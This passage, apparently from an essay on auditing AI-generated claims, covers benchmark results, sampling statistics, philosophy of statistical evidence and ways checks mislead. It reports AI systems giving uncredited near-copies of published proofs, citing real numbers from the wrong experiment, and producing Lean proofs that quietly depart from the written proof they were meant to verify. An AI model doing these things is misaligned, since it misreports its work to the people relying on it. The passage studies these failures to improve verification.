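In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions with encrypted answers for the first round of *First Proof* (2026). Members of the team already had proofs of about five pages or less. The ten questions were not a random sample. The team tried roughly 20 questions on public models, partly to find the boundary between what the models could and could not solve. They said that ten questions were too few for a benchmark.

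In the team's own tests, public models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof of one of those two already existed. Scientific American later reported that outside groups using networks of models had solved only one more. The in-house systems of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better, together solving perhaps eight of the ten.

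OpenAI first said that six of its proofs had a high chance of being correct. After the official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians, it withdrew its attempt at problem 2 and named five that it still thought likely to be correct. It also said that for some problems people had selected the best of a few attempts, and that it had sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy. Five out of ten therefore describes the proofs OpenAI chose to submit, and the success rate of a single unsupervised attempt was probably lower.

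The second round, in June 2026, had much stricter controls. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran all four systems themselves, giving each a single attempt, a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, at least two to each, without knowing which system had produced them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was so confident an expert could fix it that the correction would not need review.

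The referees graded 39 solutions and passed 17, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Many of the passing solutions still had other serious faults. Several solutions to problem 2 closely followed a published paper without properly crediting it, and the editors said that a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism. Far fewer solutions would have passed if missing citations had counted as errors.

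One missing result also made the best score uncertain. ProofCouncil, a system from an academic team, passed six problems but produced nothing for problem 6 because of a technical failure at OpenAI, whose model it used. Its score is six out of nine if problem 6 is left out and six out of ten if it counts as a failure. The editors found it plausible that the system would otherwise have solved the problem, so Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave the best score as six or seven. A rule fixed in advance for missing results would have settled how to count it.

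In the third round, held in October 2026, ProofCouncil, by then using newer models, solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). The organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to decline problems they could not solve. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Siege solved only 30% of all the problems, but someone deciding whether to rely on its proofs needs to know that 60% of the solutions it submitted were correct.

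If we treat each set of ten as a random sample of similar problems, we can calculate a range for each system's underlying success rate. A 95% interval excludes low rates that would produce a result at least this good less than 2.5% of the time, and high rates that would produce a result at least this bad less than 2.5% of the time.

| Round | System | Correct or passing proofs | 95% interval for the success rate |
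|---|---|---|---|
| February | Public models, organisers' tests | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| February | OpenAI, in-house model | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| February | Google DeepMind, Aletheia | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| June | ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | 30% to 93% |
| June | UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| June | Princeton's Momus | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
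| October | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 55% to 99.7% |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

A sample of ten problems gives only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Two correct proofs out of ten are consistent with a system that usually fails and with one that succeeds slightly more than half the time. First Proof concluded in October that frontier systems had improved. Other evidence of progress makes that very likely, but a rise from five to seven out of ten could easily come from luck or an easier set of problems. Even ten correct proofs out of ten would not rule out an error rate as high as 26%.

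These intervals understate the uncertainty, because the problems were not a random sample. For the second round, the organisers first tested several public models on the candidate problems, and those models solved none of the ten finally chosen. The scores are therefore weak evidence about routine lemmas, on which the systems probably do better. Staff with 100 AI-generated theorems would learn more by checking a random sample of them.

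Such a sample could take longer to check than planned, however. The 30 referees met for two days in June to grade the 39 solutions. If all of them worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time, three times what the staff have allowed for an audit. At that rate, 60 proofs would take about 90 working days instead of 30.

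## What a clean sample says about a document and about one unchecked claim

If 60 random audits of the 1,000 claims find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.9%. A particular report in the batch could still contain errors, and claim 417 could still be false.

### The predictive value of a pass

Someone who acts on a report often needs all of it to be right. Bańka and Chudziak therefore calculate the predictive value of a pass, the probability that a document contains no false claims given that a partial check found none.

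Let *p* be the probability, before any check, that the document is error-free. If it isn't, suppose that *f* of its *n* claims are false. A checker examines *b* claims drawn at random and passes the document if all of them are true. An error-free document always passes. A faulty one passes only if every check happens to fall on a true claim. With ten claims, two of them false, and five checks, the probability of that is

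*q* = 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.22.

In general, *q* is the product of *b* such fractions, starting with (*n* − *f*)/*n*. Among all documents, a share *p* are error-free and pass, while a share (1 − *p*)*q* are faulty and pass anyway. The predictive value of a pass is the error-free part of the total:

*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose there are 1,000 reports of ten claims each, of which 500 are error-free and 500 contain two false claims. After five checks per report, all 500 error-free reports pass, and so do about 111 faulty ones. The probability that a passing report is error-free is therefore 500/611, or 82%. If each report has 80 claims and the faulty ones still contain two false claims, about 439 faulty reports pass, and the probability is 53%. It was 50% before the checks, so five clean checks on an 80-claim report barely raise the probability that it is error-free.

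Bańka and Chudziak ran simulations with FEVEROUS, a public dataset of claims labelled by whether texts and tables support them. For each setting, they assembled 1,000 error-free documents and 1,000 faulty ones, and simulated checking a random sample of claims from each document 20 times. When they sampled five claims and each faulty document contained two false ones, the predictive value of a pass fell from 0.820 for documents with ten claims to 0.532 for those with 80. The share of all documents that passed rose from 61% to 94%. FEVER, a similar dataset with evidence from text only, gave almost the same results.

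More checks help, but slowly. For 80-claim documents with five false claims, going from three checks to ten raised the predictive value from 0.550 to 0.667. Greater length lowered the value much less when the number of errors grew in proportion. With a fifth of the claims false, the value fell only from 0.819 at ten claims to 0.761 at 80. Partial checks are therefore least informative about long documents that are almost entirely correct, which are the kind a good AI system will tend to produce.

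These simulations confirm the arithmetic, but that result was almost guaranteed because the simulated checker drew claims at random and treated the labels as correct. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not test real AI-generated documents or real fact-checkers. They add that the claims in a real document may differ in importance and that its errors may be correlated.

They also set *p* at 0.5 for documents of every length, which probably makes long ones look more reliable than they are. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, a ten-claim report is error-free 90% of the time and an 80-claim report only 45% of the time. Five clean checks raise the 45% to only 47%, because the other 75 claims are still as doubtful as before.

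To keep the predictive value at 0.8 with two false claims, a checker has to examine 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. For 0.9, the numbers are 7 and 53. This is consistent with the earlier result that 60 clean audits give about the same upper bound for a batch of any size, because the two results answer different questions. A fixed number of audits can show that few of the claims are false, but the staff have to audit a large share of them to show that none are. If exactly one claim in a batch of 1,000 is false, 60 random audits miss it 94% of the time because they leave 94% of the claims unaudited.

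A producer can exploit this by adding easy, true claims to a report, which makes it more likely to pass even though every error is still there. Bańka and Chudziak recommend either increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting document length. Shorter documents don't reduce the total work, since five checks on each of eight ten-claim reports also come to 40, but a reader who needs only one of the eight can have just that one checked.

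The staff can compare the predictive value directly with the acceptance threshold. If relying on a faulty report does four times as much harm as relying on an error-free one does good, the threshold is 0.8. After five clean checks, the staff should then use the ten-claim report but not the 80-claim report.

### The next claim and all the others

After 60 clean audits, the next claim drawn is very likely to be true, but it may be unlikely that all the remaining claims are true. To calculate these probabilities, the staff need a prior, which is a view about the batch held before the audits. The traditional choice is a uniform prior, which treats every number of true claims from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely.

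We can find the answer with a pack of cards and little algebra. We write each of the 1,000 claims on its own card, add one blank card, and shuffle all 1,001 into a row. We treat the claims to the left of the blank as true and those to the right as false. The blank is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions, so every number of true claims from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, which matches the uniform prior.

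Now pick any 60 claims. They are all true only if the blank lies to the right of all of them, and since it is equally likely to hold any place among those 61 cards, the probability is 1/61. By the same reasoning, 61 claims are all true with probability 1/62, and all 1,000 with probability 1/1,001. Given that the 60 audited claims are true, the probability that the next one is true is therefore

(1/62)/(1/61) = 61/62, or 98.4%,

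and the probability that all 940 others are true is

(1/1,001)/(1/61) = 61/1,001, or 6.1%.

The first result is an instance of the rule of succession, by which the probability of another success after *m* successes and no failures is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) traces the rule's history from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to offer odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. The philosopher C. D. Broad worked out the version for a finite batch in 1918. He found that the size of the batch doesn't affect the probability that the next item conforms, but greatly affects the probability that every item does. According to Zabell, people at the time saw this as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability.

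An argument that uses several claims lies between these cases. The probability that the next *k* claims are all true is 61/(61 + *k*), which is 95% for three claims, 75% for 20 and 50% for 61. So a clean sample may justify relying on any one claim but not on a design that depends on 20 of them. To be 95% sure of all 20 by sampling, the staff would need 379 clean audits, which would take about 190 working days, while auditing the 20 claims themselves would take ten.

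The uniform prior is only one possibility, and it is an odd one, since it treats 900 errors as no less likely than nine. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *Natural Induction*, compare it with two others. Their reference prior gives more weight to batches that are almost all true or almost all false. They also develop a proposal by the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, which starts with a 50% probability that every item conforms. Applying their formulas to 60 clean audits of 1,000 claims gives:

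| Prior | Next claim is true | All 940 others are true |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 98.4% | 6.1% |
| Reference prior | 99.2% | 24.5% |
| 50% on "no false claims" | 99.9% | 94.7% |

Under any of these priors, the staff can be fairly confident about the next claim, but their confidence in the whole batch depends almost entirely on which prior they choose. Jeffreys had laws of nature in mind and thought any clearly stated law has some real chance of holding without exception. A thousand assorted claims are not instances of a single law. If the staff expect the system to get about 1% of its claims wrong, it would be unreasonable to start with a 50% probability that the batch has no errors. That starting probability would make more sense for 1,000 theorems that had all passed the Lean checker, because their proofs would then be correct for a common reason.

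### From the batch to claim 417

If the staff know that 98% of the claims in the batch are true, and know nothing about claim 417 except that it belongs to the batch, it seems reasonable for them to be 98% confident in it. But they usually also know that claim 417 is about memory use, that it is about code, and perhaps that the system produced it late in a long session. Each of these classes of claims may have a different error rate.

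Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims are false, and 15 of those are among the 25 claims about memory use. The batch is then 98% correct, but the claims about memory use are only 40% correct. A random audit of 60 claims would typically include only one or two about memory use, and it would find no errors about 29% of the time. The staff could therefore see a clean sample and put 98% confidence in a claim about memory use that is more likely false than true.

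Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hajek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says it arises when a proposition can be classified in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. He separates the metaphysical problem of which probability is the real one from the epistemological problem of which one a person should go by. Hajek thinks the metaphysical problem disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. Claim 417 is 98% likely to be true given that it is in the batch and 40% likely given that it also concerns memory use, and on this view neither figure is its absolute probability. Hajek concedes that the epistemological problem remains.

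The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, but narrow classes have hardly any. If the staff's clean sample included two memory claims, the rule of succession gives a probability of 3/4 that the next memory claim is correct and 61/62 that the next claim of any kind is. The figure for memory claims is lower because the staff have audited so few of them, and they may have no other evidence that such claims are more often wrong. The narrowest class contains only claim 417, and the staff can learn its error rate only by auditing that claim.

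A claim can also belong to more than one class. Perhaps memory claims are often wrong, but claims for which the system ran a program are nearly always right, and claim 417 belongs to both classes. If nobody has audited claims that belong to both, the two classes' error rates don't determine the rate for the overlap. Reichenbach thought the only option was to collect more data on the overlap. For a single important claim, auditing the claim itself is probably quicker.

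### Lotteries and prefaces

Even if 98.4% is the right probability for claim 417, philosophers disagree about whether that justifies believing the claim. One difficulty is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If that is enough to justify belief, a person is justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on through ticket 1,000. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, but she knows that one will.

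In the preface paradox, an author has researched every statement in her book and believes each one, but she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, although they cannot all be true. Nothing guarantees that the book contains a mistake. Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* gives a similar example, in which fifty guests have accepted a dinner invitation and each is 90% likely to come. The host may well believe of each guest that they will come, but if the guests decide independently, the chance that all 50 come is about one in 200.

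Much like the author, the staff can be confident in each unaudited claim but not in all of them together. Kyburg would let them believe each claim, but would deny that being justified in believing several claims always justifies believing what they jointly imply. Smith objects that someone could then justifiably hold beliefs she knows cannot all be true. That result is uncomfortable, but it causes little trouble here if the staff recalculate the probability whenever an argument combines several claims. Anyone who cannot accept it can instead deny that odds alone ever justify believing that a particular ticket will lose or that a particular claim is true.

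### Evidence that is only statistical

Courts face a similar question. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines that a weaving cab forces a driver into a parked car at night. The driver could not see the cab's colour, but six of the ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. The probability that Red Cab's driver was responsible is therefore 60%, and a civil claimant needs only more than 50%. Yet most people are uneasy about making the company pay. A higher percentage doesn't remove the unease. In another of her cases, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with five. A single pellet kills him, and Thomson expects readers to balk at convicting the first man of murder on a 95% probability. Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed in experiments that people make such judgements, and call this the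 Wells effect.

Thomson suspects that people find the evidence in these cases inadequate because it lacks a causal connection to the fact. If a witness says that the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the accident. If a red cab hit a parked car four blocks further on soon afterwards, and its driver seemed drunk, his drunkenness could explain both that crash and the weaving that caused the earlier one. The numbers of cabs in town have no such connection to who caused this accident. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on her paper add her thought that a correct verdict should not be correct just by luck.

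By this standard, a clean sample can be better evidence than a count of cabs. Thomson allows that statistics have the right connection when they are evidence of a common cause, as when a workforce's make-up suggests a discriminatory policy that would also explain why one applicant was turned down. If the staff know from the logs that the system measured every memory figure by running the program, that method explains why the audited figures were right and why claim 417 would be right too. The staff have little more than a count of correct claims if they don't know how the system arrived at them.

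*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) explains the unease differently. It compares two people with lottery tickets, here called Anna and Ben. Anna knows only that her chance of winning was one in a million. Ben has read the winning number in a newspaper, and after allowing for misprints, his chance of having won is also one in a million. Most people would say that Ben knows he has lost and Anna does not, although the probabilities are equal. Enoch and colleagues point out that if Ben had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed his number, and he would not believe he had lost. If Anna had won, she would have the same odds to go on and would still believe she had lost. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false.

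A belief in claim 417 that depends only on the clean sample is usually insensitive, because the 60 audits of other claims would have had the same results if the system had made a mistake in that one claim. An engineer who runs the program and measures its memory use has a sensitive belief, because the measurement would have revealed a wrong figure.

The legal scholar Michael Pardo argues that courts should care about safety instead, and Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Pritchard, who also thinks knowledge requires safety, applies it to lotteries. A losing ticket could easily have won if a few coloured balls had fallen differently, so nobody knows from the odds alone that it lost. He asks readers to imagine somebody tearing up their ticket just because the odds were long. By the same standard, a guess could easily have been wrong,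 even in a batch where 99% of the claims are true.

Smith holds that a belief is justified only if the evidence gives it "normic support", meaning that an error would require an explanation. In his example, he sets his computer to choose its background colour at random, with 999,999 chances in a million of blue and one of red, and leaves the room without looking. Bruce, who knows nothing of this, walks in and sees a blue screen. Bruce is more likely to be wrong, since people misperceive colours more often than once in a million times. Yet Smith thinks that only Bruce is justified in believing that the screen is blue. An error by Bruce would need an explanation, such as a hallucination or a coloured light, whereas Smith could be wrong simply because the computer happened to pick red.

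Whether a clean sample gives normic support to claim 417 again depends on the process. If the system normally copies memory figures from a measurement log, a wrong figure would need an explanation, such as a corrupted log. If its errors occur here and there for no reason anyone can find, an error in claim 417 would need no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket. Smith uses a similar distinction to keep his view from casting doubt on everything. He thinks people may believe that a healthy friend won't have a heart attack tomorrow, because they don't regard heart attacks as a lottery draw.

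Smith's account has its own problems. If evidence gives normic support to each of 50 statements, it also gives normic support to all 50 together, so the host would have normic support for believing that every guest will come, even though the odds against it are 200 to one. Smith considers avoiding this result by adding a minimum probability, but he also explores doing without one. Staff with 1,000 claims clearly need the minimum. Blome-Tillmann's *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* offers a counterexample and concludes that normic support does not explain the reluctance to rely on bare statistics. Enoch and colleagues find the idea of "calling for explanation" too obscure to explain much. Smith, in turn, objects to sensitivity. A man who hears the wrong winning number on television is justified in thinking he has lost, he argues, although he would think so whether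 or not he had won. Enoch and colleagues reply that any kind of evidence can mislead, but purely statistical evidence gives insensitive beliefs even when it is good.

### The case that high probability is enough

On the opposing view, more probable beliefs are better justified, and a belief is justified once it is probable enough. Smith himself calls this view natural and says a wide range of philosophers take it for granted. Many people outside philosophy seem to agree. Ebert (2018) discusses studies in which about 80% of subjects judged that a person could justifiably believe, on statistics alone, that a lottery ticket would lose. Turri and Friedman concluded that when people deny that someone *knows* her ticket has lost, it is not because they think her belief is unjustified.

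Defenders of this view can also point out that other evidence has error rates. Enoch and colleagues describe an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time when she identifies a bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company. A court that accepts her word but refuses to rely on the fact that the company owns 70% of the local buses treats two equal risks of error differently. The philosopher Richard Foley worried that if the odds don't justify believing that a lottery ticket will lose, hardly anything justifies believing that there is still furniture in the room one has just left. Smith answers that vanished furniture would call for an explanation and a winning ticket would not. That distinguishes the cases, but it doesn't show why someone who mainly wants to avoid errors should care about the difference.

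Enoch and colleagues press this last point even though they think sensitivity matters to knowledge. They ask which of two criminal courts a parent would choose for her children. One convicts only on evidence that meets the philosophers' standards, while the other falls short of those standards but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second and call choosing the first a kind of fetishism. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper that builds on this work, calls it "knowledge-fetishism". Enoch and colleagues still think incentives give courts a practical reason to be wary of bare statistics. A similar reason applies to AI-generated claims, because if the staff accept claim 417 on the batch's record, whether or not it is true, the producer has little reason to take care over that claim in particular.

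### Acting on a claim and asserting it

The argument for probability seems stronger for deciding whether to use claim 417. If the claim is wrong, an engineer loses an afternoon whether or not her evidence for it was sensitive. If the claim is 98.4% likely to be true and her acceptance threshold is 95.2%, she should use it. Enoch and colleagues agree that statistics can justify actions, such as avoiding the sandwiches at a deli with a bad record.

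Smith seems to disagree, because he thinks it unreasonable to throw away a ticket in a million-ticket national lottery before hearing the result. But the stakes can explain that without a special theory of justification. Keeping the ticket costs nothing and throwing away a winning one would cost a fortune, so the threshold for throwing a ticket away is extremely high.

Asserting a claim is different, because people assume that someone who states a claim flatly has grounds for that particular claim. Smith's ticket holder may say "I've lost" after watching the draw, but beforehand he should say only that he has very probably lost. An engineer who passes on claim 417 should say that nobody has audited it, but she can add that 60 random audits of the same batch found no errors. A colleague can then decide whether to run the program before ordering the hardware.

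## How checks mislead

The upper bound of 4.9% after 60 clean audits holds only if the checkers recognised every false claim they examined, the staff drew the claims one at a time, each audit tested the claim itself, and the sample came from the claims the staff want to use. If any condition fails, the error rate could be higher than 4.9% even though the audits found no errors.

### Checkers who miss errors

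The detection rate, *s*, is the probability that a checker who examines a false claim recognises it as false. If a share *p* of a large batch is false, a randomly drawn claim is both false and recognised with probability *ps*. The staff see a clean sample whenever no such claim turns up, so the earlier formula sets a limit of 4.9% on *ps* rather than on *p*. Dividing by *s* gives the limit on *p*, which is 5.4% if checkers catch 90% of false claims and 9.7% if they catch half.

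A checker who overlooks an error reports the same result as one who examined a true claim, so the results don't show which has happened. The checker's confidence doesn't help much either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers each described one task they did with an AI tool and how they judged the result. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their own evaluation had no reliable association with the checks they reported, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. The survey took place in mid-2025, and people may do more checks than they write down. Still, running code can miss errors, because a sorting function may return the list in the wrong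 order without any error message.

Making checks compulsory doesn't ensure that people do them carefully. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes CoSLR, a system in which AI agents draft the parts of a systematic literature review, from the search terms to the final report. The system stops at mandatory checkpoints until a researcher makes a decision. Of 63 postgraduate students, researchers and professionals surveyed after a short interaction with CoSLR, 22 (34.9%) said they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking.

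That is a statement of attitude, so it gives no value for *s*. Some of the 22 might also check more carefully if their own names were on the review. But someone who already trusts a summary has little reason to read the underlying papers before approving it, and encountering errors doesn't always reduce that trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all of them users of language models, about plausible but false output. About half of the users said such output had left their trust unchanged, though some of them may have expected errors from the start.

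People also take agreement between tools as a sign that a claim is right. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 participants a browser extension for checking an article's statistical claims against its dataset. It offered an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a table of the data and a tool for drawing charts. Participants combined AI and manual checks in different ways, and their trust in the AI grew when several tools agreed. That is reasonable if the tools can make errors independently, but two AI tools may both misread a claim about deaths per 100,000 people as one about total deaths. A chart of the right column would expose the mistake, and participants mainly used charts to audit the AI's conclusions.

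This exploratory study tested laypeople with one article and an unfamiliar tool. Even with an exact count of the participants' mistakes, the staff could not work out how often an engineer overlooks a wrong memory figure, so they have to measure their own detection rate.

### Planting known errors

People who run a check can estimate *s*, the share of false claims that the checkers catch, by planting errors. They take claims that they have already audited and found true, alter them to make them false, and mix them into the sample without telling the checkers which they are. For example, they might change an average from 41.7 to 47.1 or drop a condition from a theorem. The estimate is the share of planted errors that the checkers find.

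Suppose the staff plant 29 errors, and the checkers find 15 of them but no errors in the 60 real claims. The estimated detection rate is 15/29, or 52%, which raises the upper bound on the batch's error rate from 4.9% to about 9.4%. These numbers are only an illustration, since detection rates surely vary between teams and kinds of error.

A sample of 29 plants is also small. At 95% confidence, 15 finds are compatible with a detection rate as low as 35%, which would put the bound at 13.8%. The staff can have at least 90% confidence in that bound, rather than 95%, because they could have been unlucky in either sample. More plants would narrow the range, but each takes half a day, so even 29 take 14.5 working days.

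If the detection rate is 52%, the staff need 118 clean audits to get back to a bound of 4.9%. If a second person instead checks the same 60 claims, and the two checkers miss errors independently, together they catch 77% of the errors and the bound falls to 6.4%. Using those 120 checks on 120 different claims would give a bound of 4.8%. At any detection rate, checking new claims lowers the bound more than rechecking the same ones. A second checker is more useful when the staff need to be sure of a particular claim. Neither approach helps with errors that nobody on the staff can recognise.

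The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real errors. If staff plant only changed digits, which may be easy to spot, they will overestimate *s*, because few people will notice when a proof cites a published theorem as slightly stronger than it is. Some of the First Proof submissions went wrong this way. The best planted errors are probably false claims caught in earlier batches, in their original wording. It makes sense to estimate *s* separately for theorems and numbers, and to keep a list of the planted errors so that staff can remove them all before anyone uses the claims.

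### Errors that come in clusters

Checking a second claim from the same report adds less information than checking the first, because claims in one report often depend on the same data file. An engineer who has opened a report's data and scripts can check several of its claims quickly, so suppose the staff choose 12 reports at random and audit five claims in each, for a total of 60. If the system read the wrong file for one report, all five of the claims audited there are likely to be false, and if it read the right one, all five may well be true.

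Statisticians measure how strongly errors cluster within reports with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the claims in each report are either all true or all false. With ρ = 0.5 and an overall error rate of 5%, finding one false claim in a report raises the probability that the next claim checked in that report is false from 5% to 52.5%.

To see how much information the staff lose, count each false claim as 1 and each true claim as 0. A single claim then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The number of false claims among *m* from the same report has a variance of

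*mp*(1 − *p*) + *m*(*m* − 1)ρ*p*(1 − *p*) = *mp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If the claims were independent, there would be only the first term on the left. The second term comes from pairs of claims that tend to be wrong together. The factor in square brackets, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is called the design effect. Dividing the number of claims by it gives the equivalent number of independent checks. With five claims per report and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 claims count as 20 independent checks. Twenty clean checks give an upper bound of about 14%. If ρ were 1, the 60 claims would count as 12 checks and the bound would be 22%.

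This conversion is approximate because the design effect measures how much an estimate varies, which is not quite the same as how often a sample shows no errors. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the exact bound is between about 8% and 13%, depending on how the errors cluster, so 14% is conservative.

The staff can detect clustering only when the audits find errors. Six errors suggest a high ρ if they fall in two reports, but not if they are spread across six. If the sample is clean, the staff have to take ρ from an earlier batch or guess on the high side.

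The simplest remedy is to draw the 60 claims individually from the full list. The original bound then holds even if the errors cluster, because every possible set of 60 claims was equally likely to be drawn. This may take less extra time than it seems. Suppose the first claim in a report takes half a day to audit and each further claim takes a tenth of a day. Auditing the 12 reports then takes 10.8 days and provides as much information as 20 independent checks. Auditing one claim from each of 20 reports would provide the same information in ten days. If the staff still prefer to audit by report, they need to check about 180 claims from 36 reports and find no errors to reach the bound of 4.9%.

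The corrections for clustering and for missed errors multiply. With 20 effective checks and a detection rate of 52%, the bound is about 27%.

### A verified proof that differs from the paper

A check can be done correctly and still test something other than the claim. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof that it can, together with a Lean formalisation. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

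Four weeks later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared parts of the Lean code with the written proof and found that they don't match. For example, Lemma 8.6 estimates the size of a function and its first *m* derivatives from a second function. The written lemma uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the second function, while the closest result in the Lean code uses *m* + 5. The Lean result is weaker because it needs an extra derivative, so it does not confirm the written estimate. The two versions also sum different infinite series to reach their estimates.

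The other difference is in a bound on an integral involving pressure. The Lean version includes a measure of how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, which the paper's version doesn't, and its proof is substantially different. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

An AI-generated Lean proof may not match the written proof it was based on. One explanation is the way the AI system produces it. The system receives a theorem in Lean and a written proof, then revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, and nothing in the process compares the code with the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

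In a small experiment, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the new proof, but the written proof still contained the error.

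Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the mismatch, which the team had noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking.

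If the written proof and the Lean proof are different, someone who needs only the theorem has lost nothing. But a mathematician who wants to use the estimate in Lemma 8.6 has no Lean proof of it, even though the paper came with a successful Lean check. The theorem, the lemma and "the written proof is correct" are separate claims, and the Lean check is evidence mainly for the theorem. The remedy is to list the claims separately, record exactly which statement Lean checked, and have someone compare that statement with the English one.

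Having an AI system translate the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid this work, because somebody would have to check that translation too. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No algorithm can solve that problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Their argument rules out a method that works for every text, but a specialist can still compare one lemma with its Lean version.

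A mismatch in the theorem itself would matter more. On 26 October OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and that this was part of another prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critic's blog post, argues that the Lean code released afterwards proves only a weak form of existence, which is not enough by itself under the official description of the problem. If the critic is right, OpenAI's claim about the prize problem is false even if the code has no errors.

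### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number can pass a check even when it doesn't support the claim. Suppose an AI system claims that a program needs at most 3.2 gigabytes of memory on a company's data. An engineer searches the AI system's log, finds "3.2" and marks the claim as correct. If the figure came from a test run on a much smaller input, she has confirmed only that the AI system did not invent it.

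*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that papers written by AI research agents commonly report numbers that exist in the agent's files but come from the wrong experiment, metric or run. The papers came from a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. A language model acting as judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity, and commentators tended to blame invented results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed all 540 released judgments and checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand against the files each agent had left behind. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were real results taken from the wrong place in those files.

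Searching the files for the number therefore misses most of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepts 87% to 95% of misattributed numbers, so it detects only 5% to 13% of them. If the staff checked 60 numbers this way and found all of them in the files, they would learn almost nothing about how common this kind of error is, because the upper bound on the share of misattributed numbers would still be between 37% and 97%.

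The staff need to establish which run produced the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that uses the words around a number to identify the result it should describe, and tests the match against decoy values close to the reported one. Human labellers agreed that 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%) were traceable to the right source. But the program certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated. People could trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another, so staff who treated every uncertified number as false would reject more good claims than bad ones. A person should check uncertified claims instead. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the traceable claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

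The figures come from 18 papers on a single benchmark, and the share of misattributed numbers may be different in a company's reports. A traceable number can also come from a badly designed experiment, so an audit of a claim that a new method works better than an old one has to examine the comparison too.

### Samples from the wrong claims

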